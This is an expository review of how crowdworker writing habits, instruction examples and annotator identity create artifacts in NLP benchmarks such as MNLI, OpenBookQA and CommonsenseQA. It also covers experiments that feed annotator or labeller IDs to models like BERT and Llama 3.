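# Annotator identity and crowdworker writing style as hidden artifacts in NLP datasets

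## How people write the examples in language datasets

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with programs that handle human language. Researchers train and compare these programs on datasets of thousands of short texts, each paired with the correct answer to some question about it. One dataset might label pairs of sentences by whether one implies the other, and another might hold multiple-choice questions with the right option marked. By the late 2010s, most new datasets of this sort came from crowdsourcing, in which members of the public complete small paid tasks that researchers post on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

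Annotators, the people paid to produce data for a dataset, do two different jobs. Labellers read text that someone else composed and pick an answer from a short menu. Writers compose the text itself. A label reveals little about the person who chose it, but a sentence reflects its writer's vocabulary, favourite constructions and short cuts, and a program can learn to use those habits as clues to the answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction when they surveyed ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They called a dataset "elicited" if people wrote its sentences, and "judged" if people only labelled pairs that software had put together.

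### Three writing tasks

The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) tests whether a program can work out how two statements relate. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels: entailment when the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction when it must be false, and neutral when neither holds. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from ten sources of written and spoken American English, including government reports, fiction, travel guides and telephone transcripts. Crowdworkers wrote three new sentences for each premise they saw: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The labels are therefore balanced within each writer's output as well as across the whole dataset, at least before any relabelling. MNLI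 copies this procedure from the older Stanford corpus SNLI (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015), whose premises are nearly all photo captions.

One MNLI premise, from the magazine Slate, is "I am a lacto-vegetarian". In the box for a neutral sentence, the writer put "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Williams and colleagues had four labellers label each pair afresh, but only for the examples held back for tuning and testing. One of the four labelled the cheese sentence an entailment. The majority among the writer's label and the four new ones became the official label, which matched the writer's own in 92.6% of cases. Nobody relabelled the training examples, so their labels depend only on which box the writer typed in.

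OpenBookQA is a dataset of multiple-choice science questions at elementary-school level. To build it, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (*Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, 2018) showed each writer a random fact from a list of 1,326, for instance that metal conducts heat. The writer had to think of a second, everyday fact that combines with it (steel is a metal), write a question and answer based on both facts, and then invent three wrong options. The question in this example was "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" The answer was a steel spoon in a cafeteria, and the wrong options were a pair of jeans, some cotton candy and a cotton hat.

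Software then rejected questions whose options differed too much in length or contained negations such as "not". Two simple question-answering programs also attempted each question, and the writer had to revise it if either got it right. Five other workers answered each remaining question, and Mihaylov and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the intended option. Of 8,140 questions, 5,957 remained. Before the researchers shuffled the options, option A was correct in 69% of the questions, presumably because people type the right answer first. Shuffling completely removes this pattern, but there is no equally simple way to remove habits of phrasing.

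*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) was built from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and the links between them. Each writer received one source concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet links to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The writer composed three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only correct answer. For example, the answer to "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" is "bridge". For each question the writer also picked one more wrong option from ConceptNet and made up another, giving five options in all. Writers were told to avoid obvious clues, such as using "open" when the answer is "door". A separate group of workers checked the questions, and a writer could stay on the project only if at least 75% of their questions passed.

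### How few people wrote how much

MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA all screened their writers and then let the good ones produce as many examples as they liked. This saves money and keeps quality up, but it also means a handful of people can write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the annotator identifiers (codes that record who produced each example) for all three datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, a study of whether writers' habits distort test results. The first two columns of figures below and the share of the most productive annotator are theirs. The averages and the five-person totals are calculated from their numbers.

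| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Average per annotator | Share of the most productive annotator | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 17.1% | 70% |

One writer produced about 1,300 of the OpenBookQA questions. The most productive MNLI writer wrote less than a tenth of that dataset, but a tenth of MNLI is close to 40,000 sentence pairs.

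The original papers report slightly different counts. Williams and colleagues reported 387 contributors to MNLI, which may include people who only labelled. Talmor and colleagues counted 122 question writers, ten of whom wrote more than 85% of the questions. Some of the difference comes from coverage. For example, the OpenBookQA total of 5,457 includes the training and development questions but not the 500 test questions. SNLI is roughly the same size as MNLI but drew on a much larger pool of about 2,500 workers.

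### Fine-tuning and the random split

The models discussed here learn in two stages. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the one that Geva and colleagues later used. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes large amounts of ordinary text with some of the words hidden, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at guessing the missing words. No annotator takes part in this stage. In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add one small output layer to produce answers in the required form and continue training on examples of a single task. Geva and colleagues went through each training set three times, ten examples at a time, making small adjustments at each step. During fine-tuning, the model can learn to use anything in those examples that helps it reach the right answer, whether or not it relates to the intended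 skill.

To find out what the model has learned, researchers test it on examples it has never seen. They usually get these examples by splitting the dataset at random, ignoring who produced each example. Talmor and colleagues put 80% of CommonsenseQA into a training set, 10% into a development set for tuning and 10% into a test set. Williams and colleagues picked the MNLI development and test examples at random within each genre and made sure no premise occurred in more than one set.

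These precautions ensure that the test sentences are new, but the people who wrote them may also have written training examples. Suppose a writer contributed *n* examples and the test set is a random tenth of the data. The chance that the test set contains none of that writer's examples is about 0.9 to the power *n*. For the average OpenBookQA writer, with 65 questions, that is roughly one in a thousand, and for anyone who wrote several hundred it is practically zero. A person who wrote 24% of the dataset will have written about 24% of both the training set and the test set.

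Geva and colleagues note that OpenBookQA's second most productive writer wrote 7.8% of its questions but none of those in the original development set. A random draw would have included about forty of that writer's questions, so something other than chance must have kept them out, possibly the screening by an in-house expert that Mihaylov and colleagues applied to the development and test sets.

Talmor and colleagues compared a random split of their questions with one in which no source concept appeared in both the training and test sets. The larger version of BERT scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the other. They attributed the difference to memorisation. Under the random split, a concept like "river" recurs in the test set with a different answer from the one in training, which misleads a model that has learned to link the concept to the earlier answer. They made the random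 split their main one because it was harder, but neither split took account of who wrote the questions.

### The artifacts found in 2018

In the spring of 2018, three groups independently reported that models could predict many SNLI labels without the premise, even though the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from it. Each group trained a hypothesis-only model, which is given the hypothesis and its label but never the premise. Always guessing the most common label gets 34.3% on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak and colleagues reached 69.0% with a neural network. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, reached 63.3% with a simpler method that treats every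 word as independent of the others. On MNLI, the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 53.9% on genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% on genres that do not, against about 35% for guessing.

A regularity of this kind, which predicts the answer in one dataset but is not part of the task, is called an artifact. Many of the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI are lexical cues, single words or short phrases associated with one label. Poliak and colleagues measured them by calculating what fraction of the hypotheses containing a given word had a given label. A word unrelated to the label would score about a third for each of the three labels. For contradiction, "nobody" scored 1.00, "asleep" 0.91 and "no" 0.84.

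A crowdworker who must quickly write a false sentence about a photo caption can deny what the caption reports or say that the person in it is sleeping. Gururangan and colleagues give an example from SNLI, in which the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence (entailment) drops detail, saying only that there are three or more people on the dock. The possible one (neutral) adds a motive, that the woman sells the sticks to support her family. The false one (contradiction), "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", contains "not". Length is also a clue to the label, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

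Some of these patterns may come from the researchers' instructions. The sample answers in the SNLI instructions replaced "two dogs" with "animals", placed them "outdoors" and added a purpose to what some puppies were doing. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that writers copied these strategies, which would be instruction bias rather than a writer's own habits. Their counts, like those of Poliak and colleagues, pool all the writers, so they mainly reflect shortcuts that many people took. Even so, no single word explains much, because the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare.

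Models that see the premise also benefit from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three systems they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Tsuchiya replaced every word of the premises with a blank symbol. Two networks he had trained normally still labelled 66.0% and 56.7% of his easy examples correctly, compared with about 37% for guessing. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) found a substantial bias of this sort in RoBERTa, a later pretrained model, which fell below chance on the hard hypotheses when the premise was uninformative.

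The extent to which human writing causes these artifacts is less certain than the SNLI results suggest. Tsuchiya found no effect in SICK, which uses hand-made rules to generate sentences from similar photo captions, and he proposed that human composition might cause the effect in SNLI. Poliak and colleagues likewise saw the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets in their survey that people had written. But their model also beat the majority guess on four of the other eight datasets, and the four where it gained nothing, including SICK, were the smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer. Models need a fair amount of data to learn a cue, so size may explain part of the difference. One of the four gains can also be explained without artifacts. In a dataset that asks whether a participant in an event was sentient, a model can answer yes for "experts" and no for "the campaign"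 because it has learned something true about the world.

Multiple-choice datasets have a similar weakness. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a model on the OpenBookQA options alone, and it picked the right one 49.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, even though the software had already thrown out negation words and uneven option lengths. A model that looked for the option least like the other three scored 50.2%. They attribute this to writers starting from the correct answer and then making up three wrong ones, which tend to resemble one another.

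## How a writer's habits come to predict the right answer

The cues that the 2018 studies found are mostly habits that many writers shared. A habit peculiar to one person can also help a model, as long as the model can tell roughly who wrote the sentence. Probability theory shows when such a habit helps and how much.

### The writer as a clue

Call the text of an example X, its correct answer Y and its writer Z, with small letters for particular values, much as Geva and colleagues do. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the text. H(Y|X,Z) is what remains after reading the text and also learning who wrote it. The difference between the two is called the conditional mutual information:

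I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

This quantity measures how much the writer's name helps predict the answer once the text is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when, given the text, the name doesn't change the probability of any answer.

A reader who understood every example perfectly would not need the annotator's name, because the text would determine the answer and H(Y|X) would be zero. Real models understand less, so X is better treated as the information they extract from the text. The name can help wherever that information leaves the answer uncertain.

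Nobody normally tells a model who wrote an example, but the text itself contains hints. The law of total probability shows how these hints matter:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

The sum runs over all the writers z, where p(z|x) is the probability that z wrote the text, judging by how it reads, and p(y|x,z) is the probability of the answer if they did. The best possible prediction from the text is therefore an average of what each writer's habits imply, weighted by how likely each writer is. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards this average because it raises the probability that the model gives to the correct training answers. The model can move towards it without keeping anything like a list of writers, by letting one feature of the text, such as an unusual spelling, change how much weight it gives to another, such as length.

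Knowing who wrote a sentence can help a model predict its label even if every writer produces each label equally often, as in MNLI. The writer's identity alone doesn't help there, but it can affect how much weight the model should give a cue. If one person writes "not" almost only in contradictions and another uses it everywhere, the word is strong evidence of contradiction in the first person's sentences and very weak evidence in the second's.

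### An example with two writers

Suppose that writers A and B each write half of a set of two-option questions. The correct option is the longer one in 80% of A's questions but only 20% of B's, perhaps because B pads out the wrong option. Both put the correct option first in half of their questions. A model that has no information about the subject can use only the length of the options and any information it has about the writer.

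| What the model uses | Questions it gets right |
|---|---|
| Length only | 50% |
| Writer's name only | 50% |
| Length and the writer's name | 80% |
| Length and a guess at the writer that is right 90% of the time | 74% |
| Length and a guess, for a new writer with no length habit | 50% |
| Length and a guess, for a new writer with B's habit whom the model mistakes for A | 20% |

Length alone is useless because the two writers' habits cancel out. A model given the writer's name can pick the longer option for A and the shorter one for B, and it will be right 80% of the time. If it has to guess the writer and guesses correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit given length alone and 0.72 bits given length and the name, so the name adds I(Y;Z|X) = 0.28 bits.

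Suppose researchers now give the model the writer's name, which it had been inferring from the text. Its score rises from 74% to 80%, but this 6-point gain leaves out the 24 points that writers' habits already contributed. The gain measures only what the model had not already inferred. A model that could identify every writer from the text would gain nothing from the name, even if it relied heavily on their habits.

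The last two rows show what can happen with writers the model has not seen in training. If the writer has no length habit, the model loses its advantage. If the writer has B's length habit but otherwise resembles A, the model does much worse than guessing because it confidently picks the wrong option.

If A instead writes three quarters of the questions, always picking the longer option is right 65% of the time, even without knowing who wrote each question. When a few people write most of a dataset, as in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, one person's habit can look like a property of the whole dataset.

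### How a slight preference becomes a cue

Writers can produce patterns like these without following any rule. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, represent a biased writer as someone who thinks of examples at random and throws some of them away. Take a feature that goes equally often with either of two answers in the writer's drafts. The writer keeps every draft in which it goes with one answer, but discards a fraction r of those in which it goes with the other. Among the examples that remain, the share with the favoured answer is

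1 / (2 − r)

This is one half when r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. Writer A's 80% corresponds to r = 0.75, which means discarding three out of four drafts in which the correct option is the shorter one. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results of many known biases look roughly as if people wrote this way, not that they actually do.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help. The share stays at 1/(2 − r) on average, while the deviation that chance could explain gets smaller. A share counts as more than chance if it is above 1/2 + z/(2√n), where n is the number of examples with the feature and z is 2.33 for a one-sided test at the 1% level. If r is only 0.1, the share is 52.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance in 100 examples but reaches the threshold at around 2,000. So a larger dataset from the same writers has more detectable artifacts, and a random split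 puts them in the test set as well.

Gardner and colleagues ran this test on every word in SNLI, with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. They found many words with modest but clear associations, including "for" and "to" with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment. They also fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when there was strong statistical evidence linking the word to that label than when there was little.

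They count any such association as an artifact, even the one between "amazing" and favourable film reviews, which reflects how people really review films. They admit that a program meant only to sort reviews should use it. Relying on a writer's habits can't be defended this way, since whether steel conducts heat does not depend on who typed the question. But a test of single features can miss these habits. In the example with A and B, it would miss length, which has no overall association with the answer. To catch the problem, researchers would have to estimate r separately for each writer, which requires the annotator identifiers.

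### Personal style and the writing task

Some writing habits are particular to the person, and researchers have long used them to tell authors apart. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) note in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* that short strings of characters are among the most useful features for identifying authors. Their experiments show that the same person also writes differently depending on the task.

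In the story cloze test, a system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. To build the test, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, had crowdworkers write five-sentence stories. Other workers then saw the first four sentences of a story and wrote a right ending and a wrong one. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him. In the right ending she finds this charming and gives him a second chance, and in the wrong one John is happy about being rejected. Three more workers rated each story, and Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept the 3,742 of 13,500 pairs of endings for which all three gave the right ending the top score and the wrong ending a neutral one.

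Because one person wrote both endings of each pair, a model could not find the right one by favoring a particular author. Nine simple baseline programs scored about as well as guessing. Schwartz and colleagues then trained a classifier on single endings, without the story. Its features were the number of words, strings of four characters, and sequences of up to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their parts of speech. It classified 64.5% of endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to choose between the two endings of a pair, as in the actual test, it scored 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best system of the time. Combined with a language model that did use the story, it scored 75.2%, a new record.

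The differences behind these scores are small. Wrong endings averaged 8.47 words and right ones 8.75. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun. They also tended to use negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and pronouns and used "and" more often.

Pairing the endings does not completely remove the influence of individual writers. It makes the writer's name useless by itself, but the name was also useless by itself in the balanced example with A and B, and there it still added 30 points when combined with length. Mostafazadeh and colleagues divided the pairs at random, so many writers probably appear in both the training and test sets that Schwartz and colleagues used. However, their classifier adds up the evidence from each feature separately, which makes it bad at using one feature to interpret another, so most of its score probably comes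 from habits that the writers shared.

The classifier also distinguished the stories' original endings from the right endings that other people added later, with 68.5% accuracy. The original endings were longer, at 11 words on average, and contained more exclamation marks. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to whether people were finishing their own story or someone else's, but different people wrote the two sets of endings, so differences between the two groups could also play a part.

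Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people write wrong endings differently because the task puts them in a different state of mind. They point out that lies also tend to have shorter sentences and fewer pronouns, but say the idea needs more research. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) instead links the story cloze cues to workers adopting predictable strategies to write quickly.

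Better instructions may reduce the effect. The instructions for COPA, an older test of everyday reasoning, told writers to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The classifier of Schwartz and colleagues scored only 53.2% on it, although they caution that this could be partly because COPA has only 1,000 examples. The effect is harder to remove once it is there. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a model that saw only the endings scored 80.6% on the original story cloze test and still scored 69.1% on a revised version.

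### Patterns copied from the instructions

Crowdworkers usually see a few sample questions before they start. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they read the samples for recurring phrases of two or more words, merged similar phrases and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of the samples in a dataset's instructions followed its dominant pattern, as did about 60% of the examples that workers then wrote.

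| Dataset | Dominant pattern | Samples in the instructions | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, years and so on | 70% | 62.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57% |
| PIQA | "How do" or "How can" | 66.7% | 43.7% |
| HybridQA | "Which" followed by an auxiliary verb | 29.4% | 25.7% |

A question pattern can be common in a dataset without the instructions having caused it, since some questions might naturally take that form. To test this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in NLP to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without sample questions in the instructions. For MC-TACO, which tests knowledge of how long events last, 68% of questions began with "how long" when the students saw samples, and 38% when they did not. For Quoref, the share of "what is the name" questions fell from 32% with samples to 8% without.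 Without samples, the number of distinct patterns also rose, from 4 to 10 for MC-TACO and from 5 to 9 for Quoref.

The experiment was small and used graduate students rather than crowdworkers. But it suggests that the topic itself accounts for part of the pattern, because more than a third of the questions the students wrote for MC-TACO began with "how long" even when they saw no samples. In MC-TACO itself, 87.6% of the duration questions have this form, so the samples probably made a large difference.

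An overused phrase can make a model look more capable than it is, even when the phrase doesn't predict the answer. Parmar and colleagues trained a model for numerical questions on only the DROP questions that follow the dominant pattern. It scored 75.7 on test questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. Trained on all of DROP, the model scored 76 and 78.9, so the questions without the pattern are not inherently harder. The gaps were smaller in other datasets and, on average, for larger models.

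### Shortcuts that save effort

Workers who are paid by the task also have a reason to finish quickly. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, tried to measure this directly. They paid 73 people about $15 an hour to write multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. They asked the writers to make the questions difficult and to do no more than eight batches of four. They recorded the time spent on each question and every keystroke.

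From these records they computed several signs that a writer was taking shortcuts:

- spending little time on a question, or writing little
- typing the correct answer in the first box
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from one question to the next
- copying phrases from the passage

Malaviya and colleagues average each measure over all of a person's questions and call the set of averages that person's heuristic trace. A heuristic here is a mental shortcut that people use to make a decision with less effort.

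To see whether the traces reflect a general tendency, Malaviya and colleagues gave the writers versions of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people say the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Of the 59 writers who had done at least five questions, 49 took the tests. The researchers report "significant, medium correlations" between the scores and the traces, and the strongest was for a single number that summarises all the measures. For time, effort and copying, they tried several versions of the measure and kept the one that correlated best, which probably makes those correlations look somewhat stronger than they are. They also stress that a correlation cannot show that a particular person used a particular shortcut.

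They then tested whether the shortcuts make questions easier to answer for the wrong reasons, using partial-input models, which, like a hypothesis-only model, see only some of the input. With four options, guessing gets 25%. A model that never saw the passage got 42.4%, one that saw only its first and last sentences got 56.0%, and one that never saw the question got 59.5%. These models did better on questions from the writers with the strongest signs of shortcuts. The link was clearest for typing the correct answer first, reusing wording and copying, and the summary measure, and weaker for time and effort. Models trained on these writers' questions also did somewhat worse on other people's questions.

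The correlations were much weaker when Malaviya and colleagues compared individual questions instead of averages for each writer. They take this as a reason to track annotators, though averaging also removes random noise and would strengthen almost any correlation. A more telling result is that they found no significant link between the shortcuts and passage length or how many questions the writer had already done. That makes difficult passages and fatigue less likely as explanations, and it fits the idea that some people take more shortcuts than others. Most writers took some shortcuts, and 68% were in the top quarter on at least one measure.

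### Why the causes are hard to separate

Readers usually cannot tell from the finished text alone which of these causes is at work. A short, bland wrong option could come from a writer who is always terse, from a sample in the instructions, or from someone in a hurry, and a model can use it equally well in each case. The causes also overlap, since copying a sample question saves effort, and reusing one convenient opening in every question gives a writer a recognizable personal style. Parmar and colleagues also suspect that writing style adds to instruction bias in ways that their search for repeated phrases could not detect.

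Habits differ in how p(y|x,z) changes from one writer to the next. Everyone who works on a dataset usually reads the same instructions, so habits copied from them tend to predict the same label whoever is writing. Once the model has learned such a habit, knowing the writer's name helps it very little. New workers who read the same instructions will probably pick up the habit too.

Saving effort is a similar habit, except that its strength varies between writers. Suppose A makes the correct option longer in 80% of questions, a third writer, C, does so in 60%, and both write the same number of questions. Always picking the longer option is then right 70% of the time. Knowing who wrote a question does not improve on this, because the longer option is the best choice for both writers.

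Personal style can point to opposite answers for different people, as it does for A and B. The model then has to identify the writer, and what it has learned about one person may be useless or misleading for the next. This is why only personal style is really tied to one person, even though the instructions and the wish to save effort also shape everyone's text.

Researchers would have to vary the writers, the instructions and the pressure to work fast independently to measure the effect of each. Parmar and colleagues varied the instructions, Schwartz and colleagues compared two tasks done by the same people, and Malaviya and colleagues compared people given the same instructions. Experiments that give the model the writer's name, or test it on new writers who had the same instructions, mainly detect personal style and can miss habits that all the writers share.

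## What happens when the model is told who wrote the example

If knowing who wrote an example helps predict its answer beyond what the text provides, a model given the writer's identity should score higher. Geva and colleagues tested this in the first experiment of their 2019 study. They put the annotator's ID before each example's text, leaving the correct answer unchanged, and fine-tuned BERT-base with and without the IDs, using the same settings.

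An annotator ID is an arbitrary code that carries no information for BERT before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the model can learn what goes with each ID, but only from the examples that annotator wrote, so the method can help only with writers who appear in the training data. Geva and colleagues measured accuracy on the development sets, which come largely from the same writers.

| Dataset | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | Gain in points | p-value |
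|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 4.2 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 1.7 | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 1.6 | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the ID made no real difference. For the two question-answering datasets, Geva and colleagues calculated it with a bootstrap test, which builds many artificial development sets by drawing questions at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. The variation in the gain across these sets shows how much the result depends on which questions happened to be in the original.

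The MNLI comparison used McNemar's test, which ignores examples that both models get right or both get wrong. If only the model with the ID is right on b examples, and only the model without it is right on c, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Two equally good models would split these examples about evenly, which keeps the statistic small. The MNLI development set has about 9,800 pairs, so a gain of 1.6 points means that b exceeds c by about 157. Assuming the usual two-sided test, the p-value implies that exactly one model was right on roughly 1,000 pairs, and that the model with the ID was right on nearly 60% of those.

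Geva and colleagues conclude that adding the annotator ID improves performance on all three datasets. The evidence for CommonsenseQA is weak, since a gain of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The 4.2-point gain on OpenBookQA passes the usual 5% threshold, but it amounts to only 21 more correct answers on a development set of 500 questions. Neither test accounts for the small change in score that usually comes from fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order, and Geva and colleagues mention repeated runs only for their later experiments. The MNLI result is the most secure, although its gain is the smallest.

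### What a higher score shows

The experiment shows that a model does better when it receives the writer's identity. Geva and colleagues argue that this gives models an incentive to capture that information. The result doesn't prove that a model without the ID infers who wrote each example. A small gain from the ID would also be inconclusive, because the writers' habits may matter little or the model may already infer most of the information the ID provides, as in the example with writers A and B.

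Five people wrote 70% of CommonsenseQA, so annotators' personal habits could affect it more than the other datasets compared. Yet telling the model who wrote each example produced only a small, uncertain gain.

The ID may also give the model information about a writer's labeling standards. MNLI's training labels are the writers' own, and people may differ on how doubtful a statement has to be before it counts as neutral. A model given the writer's ID can adjust for this, even if all the writers have the same prose style. The adjustment would usually help on the development set too, where the official label matches the writer's own more than nine times out of ten. The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of style from the effect of standards, but other researchers have studied standards alone, using people who label examples but don't write them.

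### Learning a labeller's judgments

Labelling leaves no trace in the text, so a labeller's ID gives the model information only about how that person tends to judge. Subjective questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, may have no single right answer for the ID to reveal, and the model's task is to predict what a particular person said. Any improvement from using the ID here is therefore intended rather than an artifact.

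Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, gathered eight existing datasets in which labellers disagree and trained models to predict each person's label separately. They compared Geva and colleagues' method of joining the labeller's ID to the text with giving each labeller a vector, a list of numbers that starts out meaningless and that fine-tuning adjusts along with the rest of the model. The model multiplies this vector by a weight that depends on the text and adds the result to the position at the start of the input from which BERT makes its prediction.

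The table shows their results for BERT-base on the five datasets with more than 50 labellers. The figures are percentages of labels predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns use a different split of the data, in which no labeller appears in both the training and the test sets, so the two text-only columns differ slightly.

| Task (dataset) | Labellers | Text only | ID joined to text | Labeller vector | New labellers, text only | New labellers, labeller vector |
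|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (MultiDomain Agreement) | 819 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotions (GoEmotions) | 82 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Which text is funnier (Humor) | 1,059 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference (CommitmentBank) | 496 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

For labellers in the training data, adding vectors that represent each labeller helped on every task, and most on sentiment. Four labellers rated one sentiment text, about discrimination against older people, −1, 0, −2 and −2 on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for all four. When also given two vectors per person, one for the labeller and one summarising the labels they had given elsewhere, it predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

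The vectors gave no benefit for new labellers and lowered performance on sentiment by three points, because the model had learned only the opinions of the particular people it was trained on.

Joining the ID to the text had helped in Geva and colleagues' experiments, but here it lowered accuracy in 28 of 30 comparisons across the five datasets and six models. This result is harder to explain, and Deng and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated method is needed. The number of examples per person doesn't explain the difference, because the ID helped on OpenBookQA, where writers averaged 65 examples, and hurt on GoEmotions, where labellers averaged 2,361.

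### Known labellers and new ones

The plain method does work in a larger model. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, to predict individual people's ratings. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. The model saw one of four inputs:

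- the text alone
- the text after a line giving the labeller's ID, such as "unique identifier 72"
- the text after a line giving the labeller's race, age, gender and education
- the text after both the ID and the attributes

They divided the data in two ways. In the instance split, the test texts were new but the labellers also appeared in training. In the annotator split, the labellers were new but the texts could repeat. They trained each model 30 times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They scored the models with macro-averaged F1, which gives every rating category equal weight, so a model gets little credit for always predicting the most common one.

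On the instance split, the demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. The annotator ID improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the ID brought almost no further gain. On the annotator split, neither the ID nor the attributes helped noticeably. This is unsurprising for the ID, since the model had never seen these annotators' IDs, but the attributes could have helped. If the model had learned how older women with college degrees tend to rate politeness, it could have applied this to new annotators from the same group.

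Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using the attributes as a substitute for the ID. In the intimacy data, 16 labellers were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less, so those four attributes are enough to identify him. When they compared people with unique combinations to people with common ones, the large gains came from the unique group, and common profiles brought no consistent improvement.

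They concede another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences, which may shape how they rate. That would explain the larger gains for these people on the instance split, but not why the gains vanish with new labellers, unless the new labellers' profiles were too rare for the model to have seen similar ones. They also cite a contrary result from a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which demographic information helped and IDs did worse than the text alone.

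Orlikowski and colleagues did not intend the attributes to identify anyone, but the model used them that way when a person's attributes were unique. An unusual spelling or favourite opening could identify a writer just as well.

An ID doesn't help with an annotator the model hasn't seen before, so some researchers replace it with information that anyone can supply. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit users' comments from elsewhere on the forum to predict how they would judge someone's behaviour. The model was right 71.4% of the time when given five comments similar to the situation in question, and 67.1% of the time when given five random comments. The better result is modest, because always predicting a verdict in favour of the person who had asked would be right about 70% of the time.

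### Which people are easy to predict

The averages hide large differences between labellers. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets of ratings. Most came from statistics or from recommender systems like those that suggest films, and none was a fine-tuned large language model. Each algorithm had to fill in ratings the researchers had removed, and every labeller had at least one rating left in the training data.

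For each labeller, Lowmanstone and colleagues calculated how often other people rated the same text differently. They then related this to the prediction error for that labeller, controlling for the dataset, the algorithm and the number of test ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in disagreement went with an increase of 0.025 in squared error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. With ratings from 1 to 5, this is an extra 0.4 squared points. The number of ratings a person had contributed made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

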